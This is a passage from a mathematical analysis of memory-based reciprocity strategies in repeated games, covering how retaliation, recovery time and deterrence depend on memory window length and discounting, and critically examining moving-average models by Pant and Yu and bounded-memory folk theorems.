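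(j/k) · (c/b).

Each remembered defection therefore lowers the highest permitted probability of cooperating by c/(kb). With b/c = 3 and k = 10, a player may cooperate with probability at most 0.97 after one remembered defection and at most 0.67 after ten. The limit is cumulative, so she does not have to lower her cooperation in equal steps. With k = 2, she could cooperate with probability 0.6 after either one or two remembered defections.

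The condition is necessary because Bob can hold Alice's count at any j by repeating a block of k moves that contains j defections. Each new move is then the same as the one that drops out of her window. Bob defects in a fraction j/k of rounds, and Alice has to defect at least c/b times as often as he does.

The condition is also sufficient. The average share of defections in Alice's window equals Bob's long-run share of defections. If her probability of defecting in every round is at least c/b times the share in her window, then her average probability of defecting is at least c/b times Bob's long-run share, whatever Bob does.

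All this assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues found that when implementation errors are very rare, almost all partner strategies remain nearly stable. An opponent may gain by defecting, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the error rate does.

### What one defection provokes

The way two players recover from a single defection follows from Glynatsi and colleagues' condition, although they do not calculate it. Under the mildest rule the condition allows, a player who remembers j defections defects with probability jc/(kb).

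Bob's defection stays in Alice's window for k rounds and adds c/(kb) to her probability of defecting in each of them. The reply strength is therefore

g = k · c/(kb) = c/b,

and k cancels out. If Bob goes back to cooperating whatever Alice does, she retaliates c/b times on average, at an average delay of (k + 1)/2 rounds.

Now suppose Bob follows the same rule. Because the probability of defecting is proportional to the number of remembered defections, the effects of several defections add up, and each one provokes g more on average even when they overlap. Bob's defection provokes g retaliations, these provoke g² counter-retaliations, and so on, as under generous tit for tat. Expected total retaliation is therefore again

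g/(1 − g) = c/(b − c),

now for every window length. The benefit-to-cost ratio has a large effect on the total, which is 0.5 at b/c = 3, 1 at b/c = 2 and 10 at b/c = 1.1.

The window does affect the timing. Each reply comes (k + 1)/2 rounds, on average, after the defection that provoked it, so the replies at the m-th step of the echo come m(k + 1)/2 rounds after round 0. There are g^m of them on average. Weighting each delay by that number gives the average delay of a retaliatory defection:

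(k + 1)/2 · (g + 2g² + 3g³ + …)/(g + g² + g³ + …) = (k + 1)/(2(1 − g)).

For b/c = 3, the results are as follows (the recovery times for k = 5 and k = 10 are close approximations):

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability of defecting in round 1 | 33% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Probability of no retaliation at all | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Expected total retaliation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
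| Average delay of a retaliatory defection, in rounds | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| Average recovery time | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

A longer window makes retaliation weaker in each round and spreads it later, but does not increase the total. Recovery time rises much more slowly than k because in about 70% of cases Alice never retaliates and cooperation resumes in round 1. For the longer windows, the average delay is higher than the average recovery time because it leaves out these cases and gives more weight to long quarrels, which contain more retaliations.

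The expected loss from the quarrel does not depend on k either. Each retaliation lowers the pair's combined payoff by b − c, so the expected c/(b − c) retaliations lower it by c. Adding the b − c lost in round 0 brings the total loss to b, all of which falls on Alice. Bob breaks even, because his expected losses from the quarrel cancel the c he saved by defecting. Alice loses b in round 0 and does not recover it on average, since she loses whatever she saves by retaliating when Bob retaliates. Under CAPRI, by contrast, the defector compensates his victim in the next round.

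An equalizer is a rule that leaves opponents with the same payoff whatever they do. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, worked out all the equilibria for players who respond only to the partner's last move, including in games with more than two moves. In one of their examples, players can also cooperate moderately, which costs them 0.5 instead of 1 and gives the other player a smaller benefit. Their conditions imply that, to sustain full cooperation, a player must respond to a partial or outright defection by cutting the benefit she provides in the next round, on average, by at least the cost her partner saved. The cut must be at least 0.5 after moderate cooperation and at least 1 after outright defection.

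### Stronger replies and thresholds

A player can also retaliate more strongly than under the mildest rule, but in proportion, by defecting with probability jg/k for some g between c/b and 1. Both formulas still hold. Total retaliation remains independent of k but rises steeply with g, from 0.5 at g = 1/3 to 9 at g = 0.9.

Expected total retaliation depends on k if the player does not weaken her reply to each defection as her window gets longer. Suppose that each remembered defection raises her probability of defecting by 0.09, whatever the window's length. Then g = 0.09k, and expected total retaliation is about 0.1 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 5 and 9 for k = 10. In this case a longer memory is much worse for recovery, because every defection draws the same reply for more rounds.

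At g = 1, each player in effect copies one of the other's last k moves, chosen at random. For k = 1 this is tit for tat, and after one defection the players take turns defecting forever. For longer windows, play eventually settles into either full cooperation or permanent mutual defection. The probability of permanent defection is 1/(k + 1), which is 33% for k = 2 and 9% for k = 10.

After Bob's defection, the expected number of replies still to come from the defections already in the windows is 1. Its average stays at 1 because each reply brings on average one further reply. Under full cooperation the number is zero. Under permanent mutual defection it is k + 1, because the expected replies still to come range from 1 for each player's latest defection down to 1/k for the oldest, which adds up to (k + 1)/2 per player. For the average to stay at 1, the probability of permanent defection must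 therefore be 1/(k + 1).

So at this reply strength a longer window makes a lasting breakdown less likely, even though expected total retaliation is infinite for every k.

Threshold rules also break the pattern. A player with a threshold rule always cooperates while the count is below some number and always defects once it reaches that number. If the threshold is two or more, a single defection draws no retaliation and recovery time is 1. But for any window length k, Bob can then defect once every k rounds without being punished, so the rule isn't a partner strategy.

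A rule with a threshold of one is a partner strategy, but two players who follow it never recover from a single defection. Tit for tat (k = 1) and two tits for a tat (k = 2) are examples. A counting rule therefore needs some randomness to both deter defection and let a pair recover.

### When payoffs are not additive

In the donation game, a player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one set by her own move and one by her partner's. Bob saves c by defecting whether or not Alice cooperates. Most prisoner's dilemmas are not additive. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bob gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator (T − R) but only 1 against a defector (P − S). His total payoff then depends on which moves coincide, as well as on how often each player defects.

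Lesigang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection against tit for tat. His payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. Constant cooperation would earn him 3 per round and constant defection 1, which average 2. Cutting his sequence into shorter ones therefore no longer preserves the average payoff, so the proof that he needs only k − 1 moves fails.

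More sequences can now be profitable for Bob, so Alice must meet more conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues count five instead of two for k = 2, and 18 instead of five for k = 3. One condition still has the same form for k = 1, 2 and 3. Bob gains T − R from a single defection against a cooperator and loses R − S each time Alice retaliates while he cooperates, so she must retaliate at least (T − R)/(R − S) times on average, which is 2/3 with the payoffs above.

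However, the timing of her reply now affects how strict she must be after two consecutive defections. If k = 2 and she gives this entire minimum reply in the first round after a defection, she can cooperate with probability up to 1/2 after two consecutive defections. If she waits until the second round, the limit falls to 1/3, because waiting lets Bob defect twice in a row while she cooperates, which is when he gains most from defecting.

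The mildest counting rules are no longer proportional either. A player with k = 2 who cooperates with probability 2/3 after one remembered defection may cooperate with probability 4/9 after two. The first defection lowers her probability of cooperating by 1/3 and the second by only 2/9, so their effects are not additive and g/(1 − g) is no longer exact.

She could instead choose a proportional rule and cooperate with probability 1/3 after two defections. This also meets all the conditions, and expected total retaliation is 2, the same as under the mildest k = 1 rule for these payoffs. But the same number of defections can now reduce the pair's payoffs by different amounts, depending on how many fall in the same round.

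## Rules that answer a moving average of past behaviour

When contributions vary in size, a player can respond to the average of her partner's last k contributions. A single drop lowers this average slightly for k rounds. How the drop affects her retaliation depends on what she compares the average with and whether her response is proportional to the shortfall.

Pant and Yu built a moving-average model of organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, such as the owner of an app store and the developers who sell through it. They conclude that a longer averaging window slows the recovery of cooperation. Their formula as printed does not produce that result, but a closely related rule does.

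### From contribution to response

In each round, Alice compares Bob's current contribution a with ā, the average of his previous k contributions. The difference is her signal:

s = a − ā.

A positive signal means that Bob is contributing more than he recently has, and a negative one that he is contributing less.

Alice's response to a deviation s is tanh(κs). The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around zero and flattens out as it approaches 1 or −1. The larger the parameter κ, the smaller the deviation needed for a nearly full response. With Pant and Yu's reference value, κ = 1, a deviation of 0.5 gives a response of 0.46, a deviation of 1 gives 0.76 and a deviation of 2 gives 0.96. A deviation of 10 therefore produces barely more response than a deviation of 2. Pant and Yu chose a bounded function so that one extreme act could not set off unlimited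 escalation.

The model then multiplies this response by Alice's trust in Bob, T, and by a factor that rises with her dependence on him, D. T and D both lie between 0 and 1. At the reference settings, the multiplier is T × D × (1 + D). With trust at 0.7, it is about 1.0 for a player who depends heavily on her partner (D = 0.8) and 0.17 for one who depends on him very little (D = 0.2). Because trust scales punishment as well as reward, a defection that destroys Alice's trust also weakens her later retaliation through this part of the model.

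The product is a term in Alice's utility, which she maximises when she chooses her contribution. Because it contains only Bob's contributions, it changes her utility by the same amount whatever she contributes in that round, so it cannot change which contribution is best for her. The model needs a further rule to turn the response into behaviour. In their examples, Pant and Yu simply treat a negative response as a cut in Alice's contribution, and the calculations below do the same.

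### One drop from 15 to 5

In Pant and Yu's experiment, Bob's one-period drop from 15 to 5 comes in period 10. They varied the window and recorded when the other player's cooperation returned. Their text and their two charts of such a defection give different dates:

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period with a negative response (text) | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Full cooperation (text) | 13 | "gradually", no date | Only partial after ten periods |
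| Full cooperation (chart of this experiment) | 13 | 17 | Incomplete after 15 periods |
| Full cooperation (other chart) | 15 | 20 | 29 |
| Period of recovery if it takes k to 2k periods | 11–12 | 15–20 | 20–30 |

The limits in the last row come from a proposition in the same work. Pant and Yu base the lower limit on Bob's drop staying in Alice's window for k periods. For the upper limit, they add that Alice's reduced contributions then stay in Bob's window for up to k more periods.

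The proposition limits recovery to two periods for k = 1, but in the results it takes three periods by one account and five by the other. The results for longer windows stay within the proposition's limit, though for k = 5 one chart shows recovery taking seven periods and the other shows ten. The proposition also implies that recovery time approaches 2k periods as κ shrinks towards zero. When κ is that small, Alice hardly responds to anything Bob does, so there is almost no retaliation to recover from.

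Pant and Yu also simulated 15,625 parameter settings, covering every combination of five values for each of six parameters. Cooperation recovered within 2k periods in 13,728 of them (87.9%). It did not in the other 1,897, so 2k is not an upper limit in the full model, which includes changes in trust that the proof leaves out.

The 87.9% is also hard to interpret because Pant and Yu give two different lists of the values they tested. One has windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 periods, the other has 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the lists even differ on one of the six parameters. The test is also easier to pass with longer windows, because a pair with k = 1 must recover within two periods while a pair with k = 20 has 40. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how window length affects recovery.

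### The sign of the signal

The formula compares Bob's current contribution with his recent average. When he returns to 15, that average still includes the 5, so 15 looks generous. The table shows the signal Alice can act on in each round when k = 5 and the defection is in round 0. It also shows the signal she would see if she compared Bob with a fixed standard of 15.

| What Alice compares | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
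|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's last act with his average before it (printed formula) | −10 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Bob's last act with a fixed standard | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's average over five rounds with a fixed standard | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the printed formula, Alice punishes Bob for one round and then rewards him for five. The rewards outweigh the punishment because tanh flattens the single large signal much more than the small ones. Her responses add up to about −1 + 4.8 = +3.8. With a window of k = 10 the sum is +6.6, and with k = 1 it is zero. A longer window therefore makes Alice more lenient towards a partner who defects once, which is the opposite of what Pant and Yu report.

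The proof of Pant and Yu's proposition has the same problem. They correctly derive a positive signal of δ/k for the k rounds after a drop of size δ. But they then write that the signal turns positive only after the drop has left the window, and they calculate Alice's retaliation from −δ/k.

In a worked example by Pant and Yu, the owner of a software platform keeps its programming interface stable at a level of 18 for four quarters, lets it fall to 8 for one quarter and then restores it to 17. With k = 4, the average over the four quarters before the return is 15.5 (Pant and Yu print 16.25). Either figure is below 17, so under the moving-average rule the developers should respond positively straight away. But in the example, the main developer's response "remains negative initially", and the quality of its app, which fell from 14 to 6, has recovered only to 10 three quarters later.

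This is unlikely to be a slip in one equation, because Pant and Yu (2026) repeat the formula, with a default window of five, in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, which describes a software package for training and testing learning agents. They also call a positive signal "a pleasant surprise" for the player who receives it.

A more serious weakness is that Alice eventually stops punishing a permanent cut. If Bob drops to 5 and stays there, her signals with k = 5 are −10, −8, −6, −4, −2 and then zero, because his moving average has also fallen to 5. The window length therefore determines how long she punishes a lasting defection, whereas she punishes a one-off defection for a single round at any k.

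Bob can also lower his contribution slowly. If he gives 0.1 less each round, the signal never falls below −0.3 with k = 5, yet after 100 rounds he is contributing 5 instead of 15. Pant and Yu acknowledge that a moving benchmark can hide such a decline, and they recommend fixed benchmarks where explicit service standards exist.

Tests in the software package weakly support the same conclusion. Pant and Yu found that in 504 tests, an agent never gained at its partners' expense by switching abruptly to defection. An agent that gradually reduced its cooperation over the last fifth of a game gained in 6 of the 20 games, but by no more than 0.41%. Only five of the 20 games use the reciprocity formula, so the other 15 provide no evidence about moving averages.

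### Comparing the average with a fixed standard

The behaviour Pant and Yu describe does fit the last rule in the table above, in which Alice compares Bob's average over the window with a fixed standard. Her response is then negative for exactly k rounds. After the defection in period 10, it stays negative through period 11 for k = 1, period 15 for k = 5 and period 20 for k = 10, as in their text. This rule also responds sensibly to a permanent cut, since the shortfall grows for k rounds and then stays at its full size.

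Pant and Yu do not analyse this rule, but its effects are easy to work out. After Bob's drop of 10, his average is 10/k below the standard for k rounds. If Alice's response is proportional to the shortfall, k cancels out and the total is the same for every window, as it was for the mildest counting rules. If she responds through tanh, the total depends on k:

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
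|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in each round | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rounds with a shortfall | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total response, proportional | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total response, tanh with κ = 1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

A ten-round window produces more than seven times as much retaliation as a one-round window because of saturation, the flattening of tanh at large values. With k = 1, Alice sees the whole drop at once, and the cap removes nine tenths of her response. With k = 10, she sees ten small shortfalls, and the cap leaves most of her response to each. No window produces more than the proportional total of 10, so longer windows are harsher here because the cap reduces their retaliation less.

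How much this matters depends on the units. In their simulation of Apple's App Store, Pant and Yu measure cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. If we express Bob's contributions as fractions of 15, his drop is 0.67 instead of 10. With κ still equal to 1, the tanh totals become 0.58 for k = 1, 0.66 for k = 5 and 0.67 for k = 10. The drop is too small to saturate the response, so window length makes little difference to the total. We therefore can't interpret a claim that longer memory makes a player harsher in this model without knowing how large a typical defection is compared with 1/κ.

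Saturation also undermines an advantage that Pant and Yu claim for long windows. In their example of a strongly reciprocal player, with k = 8 and κ = 1.5, they argue that averaging produces a measured response to an isolated defection and escalating punishment for repeated ones. But if each defection is a drop of 5, the size they use, a single one lowers the average by 0.625 and already produces 73% of the maximum response. Two in a row produce 95% and three produce 99%, so the punishment does escalate, but most of it comes with the first defection.

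They present the choice of k as a trade-off in which a longer window deters defection better but slows forgiveness. A longer window does slow forgiveness under the fixed-standard rule, with or without saturation, if Bob goes straight back to contributing 15 and stays there.

### When both players respond to averages

Bob may follow the same rule and cut his own contributions when Alice cuts hers. Pant and Yu include only one such reply in their proof, although Alice will respond to Bob's cut too. They do not calculate the outcome of the full exchange. The derivation below covers the simplest case, a proportional response to the average shortfall from a fixed standard.

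Suppose each player's shortfall is g times the partner's average shortfall over the last k rounds. Here g is again the reply strength, since a drop of one unit provokes cuts that add up to g units. If z is the two players' combined shortfall in a round, adding their rules together gives

z(t) = (g/k) · [z(t−1) + z(t−2) + … + z(t−k)],

with z = 10 in round 0 and nothing before it. When g is below 1, the cuts after round 0 add up to 10g/(1 − g) for every window length, the same formula as for counting rules.

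At g = 1 the quarrel never ends. As under counting rules at this reply strength, the cuts still to come from past shortfalls keep the same total, which here is 10. Once the combined shortfall has settled at a constant level z, that total is z(k + 1)/2, by the same sum as before. This means that

z = 10 · 2/(k + 1).

With k = 5 the combined shortfall settles at 3.3, so each player ends up contributing about 13.3 instead of 15. With k = 10 each contributes about 14.1. With k = 1 there is no averaging, and the players take turns cutting their contributions by the full 10. A longer window leaves them closer to full cooperation. Each player's contribution is certain to fall permanently by 1/(k + 1) of the original drop, and this fraction is also the probability of permanent mutual defection under counting rules at full reply strength.

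Just below full reply strength the players do recover, but slowly. These are the results for g = 0.9:

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all cuts after round 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Combined shortfall in round 2k | 8.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Rounds for the later shortfall to halve | 7 | 20 | 37 |
| Rounds until it stays below 1 | 22 | 34 | 30 |
| Rounds until it stays below 0.1 | 44 | 100 | 152 |

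With k = 5, the combined shortfall falls from 10 to 1.8 in round 1, then climbs to 3.5 by round 5 as the cuts accumulate in both windows. It is still 2.4 in round 10, when recovery should be complete under Pant and Yu's limit of 2k. From then on, it takes about 20 rounds to halve.

The shortfall never reaches exactly zero, so the recovery time depends on how small it must be for the pair to count as recovered. A pair with k = 10 starts with a smaller shortfall than a pair with k = 5 but loses it more slowly. It therefore recovers slightly sooner if the combined shortfall has to fall below 1, but takes 50% longer if it has to fall below 0.1. Different thresholds could also explain some of the conflicting dates in Pant and Yu's experiment.

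Pant and Yu advise analysts to shorten the window if forgiveness in their model is too slow. In the two-sided case, weakening the reply helps more than shortening the window. With k = 5, reducing g from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the total of later cuts from 90 to 10 and the time to halve from 20 rounds to about three. The combined shortfall in round 10 is then only 0.4, so the 2k limit is a fair approximation for weak replies.

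Bounding the response does not guarantee recovery either. It limits the size of the cuts, but tanh is steepest at zero, so the bound does not weaken the response to small shortfalls. If m is the largest cut a player will make, a small average shortfall x provokes a cut of about mκx. The echo dies away only if mκ is below 1, and it grows if mκ is above 1. In the software example, the main developer cut its quality by 8 units with κ = 1. Two players who both responded on that scale to the average shortfall would end up about 8 units below the standard and stay there, however long the averaging window.

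### A slower memory outside the window

*Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) gives each player two running quantities, trust (T) and reputation damage (R), so Alice's memory of Bob extends beyond her window. Both quantities carry over from round to round without a cut-off. Trust reacts quickly, and falls about three times as fast after a bad signal as it rises after an equally strong good one. Reputation damage records past violations and fades slowly.

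One violation with a signal close to −1 raises reputation damage from 0 to 0.60. It then shrinks by 3% per period, so after t periods it is

R = 0.60 × 0.97^t.

R is still 0.44 when the defection leaves a ten-round window. It takes about 23 periods to halve and never reaches zero, so some trace of the defection remains after any finite window has cleared. A second violation soon after the first would raise R to about 0.84.

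Reputation damage, R, holds back recovery by limiting trust. In Pant and Yu's 2026 version, trust cannot grow beyond 1 − R. In their example, a violation cuts trust from 0.80 to 0.56. After a full-strength violation, the ceiling is 0.40, so trust cannot start to grow again until the ceiling rises past 0.56, which takes 11 periods. The ceiling takes about 36 periods to return to 0.80. Neither time depends on k. The 2025 formula is milder because reputation damage slows the growth of trust without setting a maximum.

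Low trust reduces cooperation even when Alice's window contains only good behaviour. In the model, she weighs Bob's payoff when she chooses her contribution, and the weight rises with her trust. Because they share the value they produce together, a lower weight on his payoff gives her a reason to contribute less.

Bob cannot repair the damage just by returning to his previous contributions. Trust grows only after a positive signal, and if Alice judges him against a fixed standard, meeting it produces a signal of zero, so he would have to exceed it. Under the printed moving-average formula, he gets positive signals for k rounds after his return, but with k = 10 or less they end before the ceiling rises past 0.56. Trust would then stay at 0.56 indefinitely.

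It is unclear how much lasting damage the model generally predicts. Across 78,125 parameter settings, Pant and Yu report a median trust recovery of 111% after 35 periods of sustained cooperation, which at face value puts trust above its old level. They also report a maximum recovery of 54% after severe violations.

The App Store simulation, which covers 66 quarters from 2008 to 2024, shows that the window may matter little when slower processes are present. Pant and Yu estimate that developers judge Apple on its last four quarters, but the equation they simulate instead compares each company's current cooperation with a baseline that moves 8% of the way towards recent behaviour each quarter. The average age of the behaviour in such a baseline is about 12 quarters, compared with 2.5 for a four-quarter window.

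This baseline can also make a partial recovery permanent. After a company's cooperation falls, the equation raises it each quarter by 5% of the gap between it and the baseline, and lowers the baseline by 8% of that gap. If nothing else raises cooperation, the two meet when the company has regained only about two fifths of what it lost.

In the simulation, Pant and Yu add 0.20 to Apple's cooperation by hand in the quarter when recovery begins, to represent the lower commission it introduced for small developers. The simulation scored 43 out of 51 on their own checklist of historical patterns, but they could assess forgiveness in only one of the five phases, where it earned half a point. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about how a four-quarter memory affects recovery.

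## How much retaliation is needed to deter defection

The less the players retaliate, the sooner they return to cooperation after a defection. If Alice never retaliates, both cooperate again in round 1, but Bob then has an incentive to defect in every round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, he would get 5 per round instead of 3, and Alice would get 0. She cannot see his intentions, so she cannot ignore every mistake without also ignoring every deliberate defection. To deter him, she has to reduce his payoff by at least as much as he gains from defecting.

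If players care only about their long-run average payoff, the minimum retaliation needed to deter defection does not depend on when it comes. If they discount future payoffs, later retaliation must be larger to deter as much, and larger retaliation prolongs the conflict.

### Rounds of mutual punishment

Suppose that after Bob's defection both players defect for K rounds and then return to cooperation, as under the all-or-none rule with k = K. Bob gains T − R in round 0 and loses R − P in each of the next K rounds. A loss t rounds later has the weight δ^t, so defecting doesn't pay if

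T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^K).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 at first and then loses 2 in each round of retaliation, so the weights must sum to at least 1. For K = 2, this means δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.618.

| Rounds of mutual punishment (K) | Lowest δ that deters | Recovery time | Total retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 3 | 4 |
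| 3 | 0.544 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 6 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | Never | Unlimited |

One round of punishment is just enough to deter defection if players do not discount future payoffs, and too little if they discount them at all. A second round lowers the minimum discount factor δ needed for deterrence by 0.38, a third lowers it by another 0.07, and all further rounds together lower it by only 0.04. At δ = 0.9, two rounds are enough, and a third would prolong the retaliation without adding any deterrence.

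Deterring defection takes longer punishment when mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection. In the donation game with b/c = 1.2, five rounds of punishment are enough without discounting, but it takes eight at δ = 0.9 and 14 at δ = 0.85. Below δ = 0.83, even permanent mutual defection is too weak a deterrent.

A one-sided punishment achieves the same deterrence with far less retaliation. Under CAPRI, Bob cooperates in round 1 while Alice defects, so he loses R − S in that round and the condition is T − R ≤ δ(R − S). With the payoffs above, a single retaliation deters him if δ is at least 0.667. In the donation game the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b, the same as for permanent mutual defection, so one retaliation that the defector accepts can deter players as impatient as any that grim can deter.

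### The price of a long window under a counting rule

Under the proportional counting rule, Alice defects with probability jg/k when she remembers j defections. Bob saves c by defecting in round 0, and his defection then adds g/k to her probability of defecting in each of the next k rounds. Each time she defects, he loses b. His expected discounted loss is therefore

b · (g/k) · (δ + δ² + … + δ^k) = b · (g/k) · δ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

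This is at least c if

g ≥ (c/b) · k(1 − δ)/(δ(1 − δ^k)).

The condition covers every pattern of defections. In the donation game, each defection saves Bob c and adds the same amount to Alice's probability of defecting, whatever else he does. So if one defection does not increase Bob's payoff, no combination of them does.

With δ = 0.9 and b/c = 3, the minimum reply strength is 0.37 for k = 1, 0.45 for k = 5 and 0.57 for k = 10. The minimum rises with k because longer windows delay retaliation. Over a ten-round window, the average discount weight of a retaliation is only 0.59, so Alice has to retaliate more often to compensate. When Bob follows the same rule, her extra retaliation also provokes more of his. The next table gives the expected total retaliation, g/(1 − g), at the minimum reply strength for b/c = 3. Without discounting, it would be 0.5 for every window.

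| δ | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.32 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.63 | 14.1 | No deterrence possible |

Very patient players can use a long window at almost no cost, but for impatient ones it is ruinous. At δ = 0.9, a proportional rule with a window of more than 25 rounds cannot deter Bob even at full reply strength. (The totals assume that the quarrel runs its course. If δ is the chance of another round, the game will often end first.)

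Alice can remember ten rounds and still avoid this drawback by replying only to the most recent one. Her strategy is then generous tit for tat again, and she needs a reply strength of 0.37. If she instead waits exactly ten rounds to reply, she needs one of 0.96, and the pair can expect almost 22 further defections.

Alice must also be willing to carry out her threat when Bob reciprocates. At the minimum reply strength, each retaliation saves her c, but she loses c in expected replies from him, so she is indifferent and has no reason to break the rule. At any higher reply strength, she loses more than she saves by retaliating and would do better to forgive. If Bob realises this, he has less to fear from defecting. The all-or-none rule avoids this problem because Bob also defects during the punishment, so Alice would only lose by cooperating.

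### Exploiting a known window

If Bob knows that Alice plays tit for two tats, he can defect in every other round and earn 5 and 3 in turn, averaging 4 while she averages 1.5. This works at any discount factor because he never defects twice in a row, so she never retaliates. Of the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for k = 2, tit for two tats easily meets the one for constant defection but fails the one for alternation. Testing the rule only against an opponent who always defects would therefore not reveal this weakness.

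Bob can also accept the punishment for one defection, wait until Alice has forgotten it, and defect again. Once the defection has left her memory window, he faces the same choice as before. Her forgetting does no harm if the first defection was unprofitable, because the second would be too. But if the first was profitable, he can repeat it for as long as the game lasts. For example, when Alice plays win-stay lose-shift at δ = 0.9, Bob gains 2 by defecting and loses only 1.8 in the round of mutual punishment, so he defects in every round and exploits Alice in every other one. His discounted average is 3.11 per round, slightly more than the 3 from steady cooperation, and hers is 0.47. Under the all-or-none rule with k = 2, constant defection would earn him only 2.48.

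A subtler way to escape punishment is to end it early by making the remembered rounds fit the expected pattern. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, give an example in which two players take turns exploiting each other, which earns each an average of 2.5 with the payoffs above. They continue as long as the last M rounds fit this pattern, and otherwise both defect. Suppose only the oldest of those M rounds breaks the pattern, and the pattern would next have Bob cooperate and Alice defect. Under the rule, both players should still defect. But if Bob cooperates, the new round fits the pattern, the irregular round drops out of memory, and turn-taking resumes. Bob gives up a payoff of 1 in that round and soon earns it back.

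If the players change the rule so that both resume the pattern one round sooner, Alice has the same opportunity one round earlier, when the pattern would have her cooperate and Bob defect. Barlo and colleagues show that if the players keep making this change, they end up returning to the pattern after every possible history, with no punishment left. A longer window does not help, because every finite window has an oldest round.

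### What players can sustain with finite memory

Steady mutual cooperation avoids this problem because neither player alone can turn a round of mutual defection into one of mutual cooperation. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) use this fact in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* to prove a result for two players who see each other's moves without error. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain forever any pair of moves that gives both more than their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that an opponent can force on a player (P in the prisoner's dilemma). They need to remember only the last L rounds, for some finite L, and any defection leads to L rounds of mutual punishment.

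For very patient players, a window of L rounds deters defection as long as T − R < L(R − P), so two rounds are enough with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mailath and Olszewski state the rule for returning to cooperation a little too narrowly, saying that the players cooperate if the window contains only cooperation or only mutual punishment. As stated, this rule would make a pair with L = 2 cooperate for one round after the punishment and then start punishing again, because the window would contain one round of each kind. The all-or-none rule avoids this because it accepts any mixture of rounds in which both players made the same move.

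Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The standard version says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, but its proofs let players remember the whole game. Barlo and colleagues prove that, with perfect monitoring and very patient players, finite memory is enough to get as close as desired to any such payoffs, even if players have only a few possible moves and don't randomise. To deal with the clean-window trick, they have players regularly repeat a fixed sequence of moves to signal that all is well. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, each cycle opens with at least two rounds of mutual cooperation and then at least one of mutual defection, an opening that neither player can fake alone.

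After a defection, the players in this construction return to the cycle only once they have both defected in every round of the memory window. A longer window lets them approximate their target payoffs more closely but also delays forgiveness. Barlo and colleagues chose this arrangement to make the proof work, so it does not show that players with long memories have to forgive slowly. Such players can still use the two-round punishment to sustain steady cooperation.

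Mailath and Olszewski solve the same problem with the calendar. The players reserve every T-th round for announcing, through their moves, whether to continue as normal or punish. In one variant, punishment lasts until the second announcement round after the defection. The defector then suffers for between T and 2T rounds, and he loses more by defecting early in the cycle than just before an announcement. Both players have to keep track of the date, which a window of recent moves does not provide.

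One round of memory can be enough to deter defection when players can fine-tune their contributions. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove a folk theorem for players who remember only the last round but have a rich set of possible actions. Tiny differences between actions can then encode the earlier history. A contribution of 5.01 might mean that one round of punishment remains, and 5.02 that two remain. Players can therefore continue retaliating for any number of rounds after the defection has passed out of memory, though they can do this less freely if they can choose only C or D.

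With three or more players, memory can also affect how harsh each round of punishment is. Players with long memories can coordinate their moves in ways that a player with a short memory cannot detect, and so push his payoff below the usual minmax level. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019) shows that this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' memory to his. The effect does not arise in two-player games, which have only one punisher.

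### When players see slightly different histories

All these results assume that both players know exactly what happened. If Alice misreads one of Bob's moves, she may start punishing him while he thinks they are still cooperating. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, asked which strategies survive small differences in what players observe. They started from games in which all players see the same imperfect signal of what happened, then let the signals differ slightly between players.

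They found that an equilibrium survives small enough differences between the players' versions of the signal if it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by departing from it, and depends only on the last L signals. Two players who almost always see the same signal have very probably seen the same last L signals, so each can predict what the other will do next.

Equilibria in which an early signal can affect behaviour forever typically fail this test. Mailath and Morris prove this for strict strategies that need only finitely many internal states, provided the private signals are varied enough. Even if the signals differ only slightly, some long history would leave Alice fairly sure that Bob is punishing while she is still cooperating, or the reverse, and she would then do better to depart from her strategy. A pair that eventually forgets every offence therefore has an advantage over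 one that never forgives, because its disagreements about the past also disappear.

In Mailath and Olszewski's equilibria, a defector's net loss does not shrink to zero as the discount factor δ approaches 1, so all sufficiently patient players can tolerate the same small amount of disagreement.

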